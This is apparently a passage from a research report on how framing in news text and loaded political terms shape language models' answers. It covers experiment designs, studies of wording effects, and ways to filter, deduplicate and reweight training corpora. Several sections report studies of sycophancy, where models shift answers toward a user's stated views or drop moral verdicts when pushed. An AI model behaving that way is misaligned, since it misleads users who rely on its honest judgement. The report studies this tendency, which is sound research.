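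However, their training did not test whether a model absorbs a frame. Each example paired a claim with a label for whether the evidence supported or refuted it, and only the label counted towards the loss. To make a model more likely to accept false claims in an emotional style, De Lima and colleagues reduced the penalty for getting those labels wrong. The model never had to predict the emotional wording, which pretraining would have required.

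They also excluded moral and political frames, because such frames usually add implications that the original claim lacks. Even their simpler styles sometimes changed the content. For example, the emotional version of a plain claim that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas, called him a "legendary blues guitarist" and left out Dallas. A rewriting model that adds and drops facts in a sentence about a birthplace will probably do so more often in an article about immigration.

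The effect of a sentence depends on who says it as well as how it is worded. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes an experiment that presented the same sentences in four ways, including as the model's own replies and as entries in its own record of thoughts. In three models, the thought record produced a shift 6.4 to 8.2 points smaller than the replies did. A journalist's sentence is even further from the assistant's own voice, so a frame in the news may have less effect than the same frame in example dialogues. This is a guess, because the experiment did not use news.

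### A design that would isolate framing

A researcher could separate the effect of framing from the effects of the training articles' other properties by varying one property at a time, for example in the border story.

| What varies | Articles that favour the rule | Articles that oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | say that migrants "swamped" the shelters | say that the state will "lock up" families |
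| Order | open with the full shelters | open with the families |
| Facts | leave out that the rule covers families | leave out that the shelters are full |
| Subjects | report every week on border crossings | report every week on migrants who staff hospitals |

Each row needs two copies of the same model, one for each side, and all the rows can share a copy trained on neutral articles. If S is a copy's average support for the rule across many neutral questions, the effect of order is:

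> effect of order = S(shelters first) − S(families first)

The same subtraction gives the effect of words, facts or subjects. If the copies differed greatly in the "facts" and "subjects" rows but not in the other two, framing would be a poor explanation for the shifts in earlier experiments.

A language model would have to write most of the articles, since no newspaper publishes thousands of stories in matching versions. The rules in the *Framing Matters* (2026) prompts would suit the first two rows, because they let a model change the emphasis, tone, phrasing and flow of a scenario but not add facts. People would still need to check a sample of the articles. The researcher should also test every trained copy on the facts, because a model may learn the first sentence of an article better than the last. If the "shelters first" copy had learned less about the families, that difference would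 explain some of the apparent effect of order.

Researchers should test the effect of repetition separately, for example by training one copy of the model on 1,000 different articles with the same frame and another on 50 of those articles, repeated 20 times each. They should also mix the news into ordinary text instead of leaving it until the end of training, so that its recency doesn't exaggerate its effect.

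Each version of the corpus needs several training runs, because two runs on the same text can differ by chance if the order of the documents changes. Four pairs of versions and a neutral copy make nine versions, so five runs of each would total 45. Waight and colleagues picked a model that fits on a single graphics processor, so a university should be able to run an experiment of this size.

The tests should cover both the base model and the same model after post-training, and they should include issues that the training articles don't cover. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on one political topic at a time to study how a change of stance spreads to other topics. If articles about the border also changed a model's position on taxes, the model would have learned which political side the wording belongs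 to, as well as something about the border. The researcher should also record which considerations each answer raises, in addition to the side it takes.

### Splitting a corpus at the Associated Press ban

Rewritten articles may not resemble real journalism, so a test with real text would also help. The Associated Press (AP) ban on the term "illegal immigrant" in April 2013 makes one possible. Djourelova found that the agency's immigration coverage otherwise changed little, so AP articles from before and after the ban should differ less than articles from two rival outlets would.

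A researcher could train one copy of a model on AP immigration reports from April to December 2012 and another on reports from the same months of 2013. The events would still differ, because the US Senate passed a major immigration bill in June 2013. Reuters reported on the same events and kept the term until 2014, so two more copies trained on Reuters could show how much the events alone mattered:

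> effect of the ban = (S for AP 2013 − S for AP 2012) − (S for Reuters 2013 − S for Reuters 2012)

The test questions should use neither "illegal immigrant" nor its replacements.

An even closer comparison would use only the 2012 articles and vary only the banned term. One copy of the model could train on the articles as published, a second on versions that say "undocumented immigrant" instead, and a third on versions that say only "immigrant". The second copy would show the effect of changing the label, and the third would show the effect of removing legal status, which is closer to what AP reporters did.

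Any effect is likely to be small, as it was among readers. Existing models were also trained on many uses of both terms, so a few thousand more articles may not shift what they have learned. A small model trained from scratch on a corpus with known dates would avoid this problem, but its answers would be less coherent.

The ban might also change what a model associates with the term, which questions that omit the term would miss. Suppose a corpus has 60 neutral agency reports and 40 hostile editorials that use "illegal immigrant". A model would learn to predict hostility in 40 percent of articles with the term. If the agency drops the term but the editorial writers keep it, that figure rises to 100 percent. The corpus would contain no more hostility than before, but the model could respond more strongly to a user who writes "illegal immigrant". To detect this, the researcher would have to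 keep other outlets' articles in the training text and ask each question both with and without the term.

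## How loaded words in a question move a model's answer

A model trained on the toy corpus would usually call the same tax fair when a question used "estate tax" and unfair when it used "death tax". If real models have learned similar associations, changing only the words in a question should change their answers too. Researchers can test this without seeing any training data, and the answers do change. The cause is harder to identify, because a user's choice of words also hints at the user's politics, and two terms for the same thing rarely have exactly the same meaning.

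### Matched terms on ten political issues

*Framing the Narrative*, by Olivia Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, is the most direct test of how loaded words in a question move a model's answer. The researchers asked ten models about ten contested issues in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some issues apply in only one or two of the countries, so there were 23 combinations of issue and country. For each combination, the researchers wrote pairs of statements proposing the same policy, one in its supporters' vocabulary and one in its opponents'. A language model suggested the terms, and the researchers reviewed them.

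One pair is about British military aid to Ukraine. In the supporters' version, the aid goes to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". In the opponents' version, it goes to "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation". The model answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score for the pair is:

> shift = answer to the supporters' wording − answer to the opponents' wording

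If a model agrees with the first version (4) and disagrees with the second (2), the shift is 2. This is also a reversal, because the answers fall on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint. If a model strongly agrees with the first (5) and agrees with the second (4), the shift is 1 and there is no reversal. A model that agrees with every statement scores 0, so the tendency to agree, which distorts many questionnaires, cannot produce a shift here.

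The researchers also asked each pair in open-ended form, and the models answered in up to 50 words. Three of the ten models then scored every answer on the same scale, without being told which model had written it, and the researchers used the median score.

The average shift across both formats was 0.74 points. Every model moved in the expected direction in both, but by very different amounts. In multiple choice, the shift ranged from 0.16 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 1.55 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

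The seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, reversed on 16.9 percent of pairs, compared with 4.2 percent for the three closed models. In multiple choice, however, one closed model, GPT-6 Luna, reversed on 20.9 percent of pairs, close to the open-weight average of 24.0 percent, while the other two reversed on less than 1 percent. In open text, the open-weight rate ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent, depending on which model did the scoring. The average shift hardly depended on the scorer, so it is the better measure.

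The shift also varied by issue:

| Issue | Both formats | Multiple choice | Open text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and Gaza | 1.10 | 1.38 | 0.82 |
| Gun control | 1.01 | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| Russia and Ukraine | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Healthcare | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Climate | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.53 |
| Abortion | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| LGBT+ rights | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Brexit | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
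| Indigenous rights | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Immigration | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Immigration ranks last in the table, although the dispute over its vocabulary is among the best known. People's reactions were also weak and unreliable when researchers swapped labels that both referred to legal status. But the ranking depends on how loaded the chosen terms were, and it is hard to check whether the gun control pairs were as loaded as the immigration pairs. The table therefore doesn't show which issues' framing models have absorbed most.

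### Questions with a built-in premise

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested premises, which are closer to emphasis framing. One American premise was that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and its counterpart was that immigration lowers wages and takes jobs from American workers. The average shift was 1.14 points, larger than the shift for terms, but the two figures measure different things.

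The premise statements make separate claims, so the researchers reversed the scale for the opponents' statement by subtracting the answer from 6. A model that consistently favours immigration might agree with the first statement (4) and disagree with the second (2), which gives a shift of 4 − (6 − 2) = 0. A model that agrees with both gets 4 − (6 − 4) = 2. A tendency to agree therefore inflates the result for premises, though it cancels out for matched terms. The two claims are also compatible, since immigrants might pay more than they receive and still lower some wages. The open-weight models agreed with both sides' statements on about a fifth of the combinations of issue and country, and these combinations accounted for 38 percent of their total shift.

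In open text, the premise becomes part of the question, as in "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A model that only explains the argument will look hostile to immigration. Mistral Large had the largest shift in this format, at 2.21 points, though part of that shift probably comes from the model answering the question as asked. *FramingQA* (2026), a test of questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics, treats this as a failure of reasoning rather than independence, because the model accepts a false assumption in the question and reasons from it without any pressure from the user to agree.

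Questions that used both supporters' terms and their premises moved answers 0.74 points from the models' answers to national election survey questions. Opponents' wording moved them only 0.23 points the other way. The supporters' side was usually the liberal one, so models may move more easily in the direction they already lean. The survey questions may also differ from the experimental ones in ways other than loaded wording, which would make the comparison unreliable.

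### Chinese headlines

A headline is a useful test because it expresses a newspaper's framing, not the user's opinion. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) first rated 63,926 headlines from three Chinese outlets, published between January and September 2026, on a five-level scale from plain description to several manipulative devices at once. The top two levels covered 6.8 percent of headlines from the state news agency Xinhua, 10.1 percent from China News Service and 17.2 percent from Jingchu Net. In health news the share was 25.2 percent. The most common device was a shocking number.

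They then wrote five headlines for each of 60 events, half of them real and half invented. One headline was a plain baseline. The other four each used a different framing: a negative verb, emotional wording with an approximate number, a positive angle, or the passive voice. Four Chinese models rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, both on five-point scales.

The negative verb raised the models' ratings of misleadingness by 0.33 to 1.06 points. This is not obviously an error, since a headline with a harsher verb may well be more misleading. When 20 people rated the headlines about the real events, the negative verb raised their ratings by a similar amount, 0.76 points. In this task the models were mostly recognising a frame.

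Severity is different, because the event was the same whatever the headline. Emotional wording raised the severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and the positive angle lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. Still, a reader who has only a headline must judge the event from its wording, and can reasonably assume that journalists keep their most alarming words for the worst events. When Zhou and Zhang supplied the article as well, the distortion shrank by 54 to 80 percent, depending on the model. More than half of it therefore came from a lack of information. The rest is harder to defend, because the model had the facts.

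The pattern was much the same for invented events as for real ones, so the models must have relied on what loaded words usually signal, not just on recall of how the press had covered a particular story. But the emotional headlines also replaced exact numbers with approximate ones, so the effect can't be attributed to word choice alone. In 29 pairs of published headlines, the manipulative version raised severity ratings by only 0.19 to 0.54 points. Zhou and Zhang give no margins of error for the main comparisons, which rest on 60 events.

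### "Should" and "should not"

Models also change their answers when the wording carries no approval or disapproval. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Each model had to agree or disagree that he should rob it and, in a separate test, that he should not.

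Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the act. Four small open-weight models supported the proposed acts 24 percent of the time when the question used "should" and 77 percent when it used "should not". Support rose from 25 to 34 percent among American commercial models and fell from 37 to 21 percent among Chinese commercial models. On the robbery alone, the American models' support rose from 40 to 98 percent.

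The 77 percent reflects the small models' tendency to disagree with most statements, rather than a moral collapse. They agreed with "should not" statements only 23 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with "should" statements.

Human coders found that the count also overstates support. Of 102 answers it treated as support, 39 did not support the act, and in most of those the model's reasoning opposed it. Using the coders' judgements, Elkins and Chun estimate that support across all the models was 34 percent for "should" and 26 percent for "should not", a much smaller gap than the count gave. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was also less than half as sensitive to the wording as the version that doesn't. This matters for *Framing the Narrative*, which switched reasoning off in the three closed models and one of the open-weight ones.

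*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even larger swing. Rewording one scenario in a logically equivalent way raised the share of models' answers that chose a particular option from 4.3 to 68.8 percent.

Models' answers are so sensitive to wording of any kind that a change in an answer is, by itself, poor evidence of a moral association. The direction of the change is better evidence. If models were merely erratic, a supporter's vocabulary would sometimes turn them against the policy. In the open-text answers that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues collected, such reversals made up no more than 1 percent of pairs, whichever model did the scoring. Both versions of each pair also propose the same policy, so a general tendency to disagree would cancel out when the two answers are compared.

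### Different words, different claims

Some of the shift may be justified. Unlike "special military operation," "unprovoked invasion" implies that Ukraine did nothing to bring on the attack, and anyone who accepts that has a better reason to send weapons. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that their terms are not strict synonyms and say they tested loaded rather than equivalent wording.

Webson and colleagues use truth conditions, the circumstances in which a sentence is true, to separate connotation from meaning. They treat "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" as true of the same people and different only in connotation. By that standard, a question about immigration policy stays the same when the label changes. *Framing the Narrative* gives "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" as an example of its immigration terms. If its other immigration pairs are similar, the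 shift of 0.28 on that issue may be closer than the overall average of 0.74 to the effect of connotation alone. That is a guess, since developers may also have trained their models to be careful with these words.

### Agreement with the user

Many models tend to give the answers users seem to want, which researchers call sycophancy. A user who writes "the Kiev regime" has probably revealed a view on the war, and the model may be agreeing with that view.

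This explanation also relies on learned associations, because a model can infer a user's politics from a word only if it has learned who uses that word. But here the model adjusts its answer to suit the user, whereas in the other explanation the word changes the model's judgement directly.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues separately measured how much models agree with the user. They put a short biography of the user before survey questions that contained no loaded terms, and varied the user's politics, race, gender, age and education. In the eight models with enough usable answers, calling the user liberal instead of conservative moved the answer by 0.61 to 1.48 points. The other details had far less effect. Models adapt to a user's declared politics about as much as they respond to loaded terms.

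But the models that adapted most to the user were not always the most sensitive to words. Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest gap between liberal and conservative users, yet of the seven open-weight models it responded least to loaded terms in both formats. From Google's Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the gap between liberal and conservative users grew from 1.11 to 1.47 points, while the effect of terms in multiple choice barely changed. If agreement with the user fully explained the effect of loaded terms, the two effects should rise and fall together. Eight models are too few to rule that explanation out, and models may respond differently to a biography that states the user's politics than to a word that only hints at them.

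This account also has trouble explaining the headline experiment, because the user in that experiment expresses no view. But a model could still be deferring to the newspaper, and deference to a source is also different from a moral association.

### Base models agree with users too

An obvious test is to put the matched pairs to both a base model and the assistant developed from it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say this comparison is needed to locate the cause, but they did not make it. The case for the test relies on the common assumption that word associations come from pretraining and sycophancy from post-training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains why post-training could produce sycophancy. People comparing two answers may prefer the one that accepts their premise, in which case a model trained to produce preferred answers learns to agree with them.

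*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. When a user stated an opinion and asked for the model's, the models sided with the user about 72 percent of the time after pretraining (50 percent would mean no tendency either way) and 92 to 94 percent of the time by the end of post-training. But when a statement had a built-in assumption, most of the models accepted the assumption about as often at the start of post-training as at the end, and the rate was high throughout.

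Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" moved every base model towards B on factual multiple-choice questions. Merely mentioning B without recommending it, as in "One of the listed options is B", also moved every base model towards B, with at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. Some of the influence of a loaded word may likewise come from simply making related words more likely in the answer, regardless of who said it or why.

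The same holds for moral questions. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 stages of training. They inserted a verdict on a short moral story into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user disagree. In one story, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The probability that the base version of OLMo 3 7B dropped its verdict was 0.54 higher after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark. Most of the models had this tendency before post-training, which then strengthened or weakened it.

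*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that produce agreement with a user's opinion. Attention heads are components that carry information between tokens. Most of the strongest of these heads already produced agreement in the base model, though instruction tuning more than doubled the effect of those in the early layers.

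A base model could therefore respond to "death tax" for either reason. The reasons are also hard to tell apart in principle in a base model, because next-word training rewards continuing a text in the same spirit.

### A comparison that would separate them

The comparison has to vary both the stage of training and who uses the loaded word. "Death tax" and "estate tax" suit this comparison because differences in meaning should matter little. The table shows how far each explanation predicts the answer will move against the tax, compared with the answer to a plain question about the estate tax.

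| What the user writes | If the word itself moves the judgement | If the model agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| asks about the "death tax" | a clear shift | a clear shift |
| supports the "estate tax", but quotes a headline that says "death tax" | some shift against the tax | a shift in favour of it |
| opposes the tax, but calls it the "estate tax" | little or no shift | a clear shift |

A researcher would test all of these prompts on the base model, the model after training on example dialogues, and the finished assistant. If the quoted headline had the same effect at every stage, that effect would likely come from pretraining. If only the user's stated opinion had more influence in the later stages, post-training would have made the model more agreeable without changing what it associates with the word.

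Counting how often a loaded word reverses a model's answer would be a misleading measure of the word's effect. Yao and colleagues note that a suggestion changes an answer only if its push is at least as large as the lead of the model's first choice. Suppose a word pushes a base model and an assistant equally, by 1.5 units. If the base model's first choice leads by 1 and the assistant's leads by 5, the base model may change its answer but the assistant will not. The assistant would then look immune, even though the word affected both models equally. In Yao and colleagues' tests, post-training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20.

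Neutral answers cause a similar problem. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark built from politicians' social media posts, found that instruction tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1 to 22.1 percent in Gemma 3 12B, and also raised it in a Llama and a Qwen model. An assistant that answers "neutral" to both versions of a question has a shift of 0, whatever it has learned about the words. The probabilities it assigns to each possible answer would show more.

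Nobody appears to have made this comparison with contested political terms. Yang and colleagues came nearest, but they tested assumptions and opinions rather than matched vocabulary. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) used a different method that would also suit the question. They trained two base models separately on their own example dialogues and on each other's, then measured 32 cognitive biases, including equivalence framing. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same dialogues. This suggests that the overall pattern comes more from pretraining than from the dialogues, but it does not show whether framing alone follows that pattern, and none of the tests used partisan vocabulary.

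Researchers could run the missing experiment on the published stages of OLMo 3, but they would need to report results for each word pair as well as the average. Huang and Cai found that post-training mostly determines which moral questions a finished model gives way on, even when its overall tendency to give way predates post-training. Post-training could similarly make a model more sensitive to "death tax" and less sensitive to "illegal alien" without changing the average effect of loaded words.

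## Selecting and reweighting the training text

If a model learned from its training text to call the "death tax" unfair, a developer could try to change that text. The simplest methods leave each document unedited and change only whether, or how often, the model trains on it. Developers already select documents when they clean a web crawl. They seldom do so for political reasons, but the cleaning can still shift the slant of the corpus.

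### Blocking outlets

A filter can drop every page whose web address is on a blocklist. This takes almost no computation, since no program has to read the pages, and outsiders can check the list if the developer publishes it. But blocking an outlet removes its facts along with its frames. If the only newspaper that reports on the border shelters also calls them "swamped", blocking it leaves less information about the shelters in the training text.

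Blocking can also miss most of the text it is meant to remove. Most of the Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues traced was on sites that such a list would probably not include, and American agency reports also spread from site to site. Large outlets may also have little effect on the overall lean of the training data. In OLMo 3, their share of documents is about a tenth as large in the second dataset as in the main one, yet Ceron and colleagues found nearly the same ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents in both. This is only weak evidence, because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

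A filter that looks for copied passages instead of addresses should catch more. Waight and colleagues used one to clean the general Chinese web pages in their training experiment, but they did not train another copy of the model on the uncleaned pages, so their experiment does not show how much the filter changed the model's answers.

### Quality filters

Most of a web crawl is poor training material, such as spam and lists of products, so developers pick out the better pages with a classifier trained to recognise text that resembles a reference collection. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes one filter that compared pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with English Wikipedia, two collections of books and a set of selected web pages. The classifier has to be small and fast because it must score every page. Developers may keep some low-scoring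 pages at random, because no reference collection contains every kind of good writing.

Such a filter can change the political mix without using any information about politics. Suppose it keeps each article with a probability equal to the article's score. Suppose also that a broadsheet's articles score 0.6 on average and a tabloid's score 0.2. If each paper published 1,000 articles, the model would train on about 600 from the broadsheet and 200 from the tabloid. The broadsheet's share would rise from half to about three quarters, and any term that only the tabloid used would become rarer.

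In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) tested whether quality filters favor writing from particular social groups, using articles from American high school newspapers linked to data about each area's population. School newspapers suit this test because their writers are close in age and cover similar subjects. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction to the field, cites the study as evidence that quality filters can over-represent writing typical of wealthier or more educated groups. Since education and wealth are related to how Americans vote, a filter could unintentionally change a corpus's political slant.

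Gururangan and colleagues also found that the filter's scores did not match three other measures of quality: factuality ratings for news sources, standardised test scores and literary awards. A developer who expects a quality filter to favour trustworthy outlets may therefore get outlets that only sound like an encyclopedia. Many filters also treat newswire as a model of good writing, so they probably favour the vocabulary of news agencies, which included "illegal immigrant" until 2013.

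Filtering seems to have a limited effect on political direction so far. Ceron and colleagues found that four pretraining corpora with different amounts of filtering leaned the same way on each of eight policies. The strength of the lean varied more. The Pile and RefinedWeb, the least curated of the four, differed significantly from both OLMo 3 datasets on foreign policy and free markets. But the corpora also draw on different sources and years, so filtering may not explain these differences. A cleaner test would apply several filters to the same crawl and label what each one kept.

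### Removing duplicates

Developers remove copies to save computation and to stop a model from memorising text. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near copies, a program can break each page into short overlapping sequences of words and compare two pages:

> overlap = sequences that both pages contain ÷ sequences that either page contains

The similarity score for two pages is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences they contain between them, so identical pages score 1. Suppose two newspapers each print an article of 600 sequences, and half of each article comes from the same agency report. The articles share 300 sequences and contain 900 different ones between them, so they score 0.33. A filter that removes pages scoring above 0.8 would keep both, and the agency's wording would appear in the training text twice.

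Deduplication involves a partly political choice about whether a column that 30 newspapers printed should count once or 30 times. In the toy corpus of 1,000 articles about one tax on inheritance, 460 favour the tax and 540 oppose it, and 360 of the opposing articles call it the "death tax". Suppose 180 of those 360 are copies of six columns, each printed 30 times. Keeping one copy of each column leaves 186 opposing "death tax" articles and 826 articles in all. The share in favour rises from 0.46 to 460 ÷ 826, or 0.56, so most of the corpus now favours the tax. Someone could defend either share, since counting every copy reflects how many editors chose to print a column, while counting each column once reflects how many people wrote one.

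It is unclear how removing duplicate articles affects a real model's stance. Ceron and colleagues examined only the deduplicated version of the Pile, so their results don't show what removing the copies changed. Reblitz-Richardson's work on repeated statements suggests that a model learns the exact wording of copies more than a judgement it can apply elsewhere. If so, removing them would change the model less than one would expect from the article counts.

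### Balancing by slant

A developer can also keep every article but give some more weight than others. To give favourable and hostile articles about the tax equal total weight in the toy corpus, the developer weights each favourable article by 500 ÷ 460, or about 1.09, and each hostile one by 500 ÷ 540, or about 0.93.

| Name used | Weighted articles in favour | Weighted articles against | Share in favour before | Share in favour after |
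|---|---|---|---|---|
| estate tax | 456.5 | 166.7 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| death tax | 43.5 | 333.3 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| All articles | 500 | 500 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Balancing removed the overall lean, but the difference between the two names grew slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62. The weights multiply the odds of a favourable verdict by 1.17 whichever name an article uses, so those odds are still 21 times higher for "estate tax" than for "death tax". A user who writes "death tax" will get much the same answer as before.

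Even the default lean is correct only if the model treats a plain question as a typical draw from the corpus. If the question's dry wording makes the model give "estate tax" articles a weight of 0.9, balancing moves the probability of "fair" further from even, from 0.64 to 0.67.

To remove the response to wording, the developer would have to balance the articles within each name. The 40 favourable "death tax" articles would then count five times each, and the 360 hostile ones would count 0.56 times. Statisticians estimate how much information survives such uneven weights with this formula:

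> effective number of articles = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

For the "death tax" articles this gives 144, so the developer has in effect thrown away almost two thirds of the 400. The 40 articles may also be unusual, because a writer who supports the tax but calls it the "death tax" is probably quoting an opponent. The developer would also need a list of loaded terms for every issue, along with enough articles on both sides of each one.

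Balancing a real corpus also requires labels, and the easiest method is to label each document by its outlet's political leaning. In RefinedWeb, left-leaning outlets on Ceron's list supplied 1.34 percent of documents and right-leaning ones 0.22 percent, so each document from a right-leaning outlet would have to count about six times to balance the two sides. But many of an outlet's articles have no slant, so equal numbers of articles could still include unequal numbers of partisan ones.

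Labelling each document is more precise but slow. Ceron and colleagues needed about a day on one large graphics processor to label 100,000 documents, so a billion documents would take one processor about 27 years. Smaller classifiers would be faster, but the two they trained had F1 scores of only 0.50 and 0.59, compared with 0.73 for the pair of large models they used.

The labels could also introduce a political lean, because the pair of models missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones. If a developer used the models to delete partisan text from a corpus with 100 articles from each side, about 41 left-leaning articles and 25 right-leaning ones would remain, making the corpus 62 percent left-leaning.

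No one appears to have published an experiment comparing a model pretrained on an unaltered corpus with one pretrained on a politically balanced version of it. Ceron and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Raising the share of rare views

An under-represented view need not be one side of a party dispute. A corpus may contain thousands of articles about migrants and very few by them. If a view makes up a share s of the text and the developer makes each of its documents count k times, its new share is:

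> new share = ks ÷ (1 − s + ks)

If a group's writing makes up 2 percent of the training text, giving it a weight of 5 raises its share to 9.3 percent. But this repeats the same texts, so a handful of authors would stand in for a large group, and the model might learn their favourite phrases instead of their reasons. A milder way to protect unusual writing is to keep a random selection of the pages that a quality filter scores low, which doesn't require political labels.

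A rare view may affect a model even if it makes up far less than half the corpus. Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers with a small amount of scripted news, although the same amount scattered through a full corpus would probably have less effect.

### Removing a subject

Filtering a whole subject out of the training text can greatly weaken a model's ability in that subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining and tested models of widely different sizes. For the largest, filtering reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would. Filtering individual tokens worked better than filtering whole documents because it reduced medical ability by the same amount while harming other abilities less.

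A model trained on a corpus with immigration removed could still have a stance on it. A model cannot easily reconstruct medical knowledge from other text, but it can judge a border rule using associations with families, crime and law from anywhere in the corpus. Rathi and Radford also found that developers could still align the filtered models on medical subjects. If the same holds for politics, post-training would have more influence over the stance of a model trained on little text about immigration.

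Token filtering could in principle skip "swamped" and keep the rest of the report on the shelters, but it couldn't correct for a story that opens with the shelters and mentions the families last, because no single word creates that frame. Rathi and Radford found that filtering can tolerate noisy labels if the model gets enough pretraining computation. This is only partly reassuring for political text, where labeling errors may fall more heavily on one side.

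### Choosing a target

All these methods need a target, which the filter cannot determine. *Language Models* calls deciding what counts as better training data a "subjective question of values and norms".

Equal weight for both sides is the easiest target to explain and check, and developers who use it don't have to decide who is right about the estate tax. But many disputes have more than two sides, and someone has to decide which ones to include. Ceron and colleagues reject equal balance partly because giving every opinion the same space could mean including defenses of Nazism, and so conflict with constitutions or human rights.

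Giving opposing claims equal weight creates false balance on factual questions. If 95 articles correctly report that a tax applies only to large estates and 5 claim that every family pays it, balancing the corpus would make this look like an open question. A developer could try to balance only the moral verdicts, but an article usually contains both factual claims and a verdict, and giving it more weight amplifies both.

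Matching public opinion has some democratic appeal, and surveys provide a number to aim for. But that number depends on which public the developer surveys and, as Rasinski's questions about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" showed, on how the questions are worded. A majority can also be wrong about the facts or unfair to a minority. And if news framing has already moved public opinion, as the Associated Press ban suggests, the survey results reflect some of the influence the developer wants to remove.

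Expert judgement is the best target for questions that evidence can answer. Economists can estimate how many families sell a farm to pay inheritance tax, and a model should reflect a good estimate even if most articles leave it out. But no estimate can settle whether taxing inheritance is fair, and tax experts have no special authority on that question. A developer could use expert judgement for facts and give each side equal weight on values, but the filter would then have to separate facts from values within each article. That is harder than labelling framing, a task on which human annotators often disagree.

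Ceron and colleagues prefer documenting a corpus's composition to correcting it. They argue that ideological neutrality may be unreachable, but that good documentation would let outsiders audit a model and trace its behaviour to its data. This approach avoids choosing a target, and it suits the current evidence, because nobody has yet shown what balancing a corpus would do. But someone who asks a chatbot about the tax is unlikely to read the documentation first, and an uncorrected corpus favours whatever views the web contains. The documentation would also have to be detailed. For the balanced toy corpus, a report that half the articles favour the tax would be accurate but would omit which articles say "estate tax" and which say "death tax".

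*Language Models* suggests adapting the training data to different communities instead of using a single standard. That would respect real differences in values, but it could also give each community a model that repeats the framing in that community's newspapers.

### American procurement rules

The US government requires neutrality only in the models it buys. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set out the policy, and a memo by Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, explains how agencies should apply it. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. Agencies had until March 2026 to write these principles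 into their purchasing policies. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

Vought's memo requires vendors to supply a usage policy, a summary of the model, system or data, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts. The memo does not require vendors to publish or balance their training corpora.

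A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires that a model's default answers not favour any party, ideology or viewpoint, or "intentionally embed partisan framing in generic informational queries". Contractors must also give notice before they change training data sources in ways likely to affect neutrality, as far as they know the sources and can disclose them.

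The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, went further in a draft clause but then weakened it. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that the June draft listed training-data selection among the ways a contractor might introduce ideological content. The final clause took effect on 19 October and, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, mostly drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. It instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

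The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The March draft used the same phrase, and the law firm Baker Botts objected then that the clause gave no standard for distinguishing ideological content from a legitimate safety measure.

The word "intentionally" in the memo and the Energy Department's clause could discourage developers from balancing their training text. A developer who reweights the articles about a tax has made a deliberate choice about politics, even if the aim was neutrality, and might have to defend it, whereas one who trains on web text without adjusting it has not deliberately encoded its slant.

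The GSA clause gives developers a small reason to publish their data. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, contractors need not pass the clause's foreign-control requirements on to suppliers of fully open models, whose training data anyone can inspect.

### Training-data summaries in the European Union

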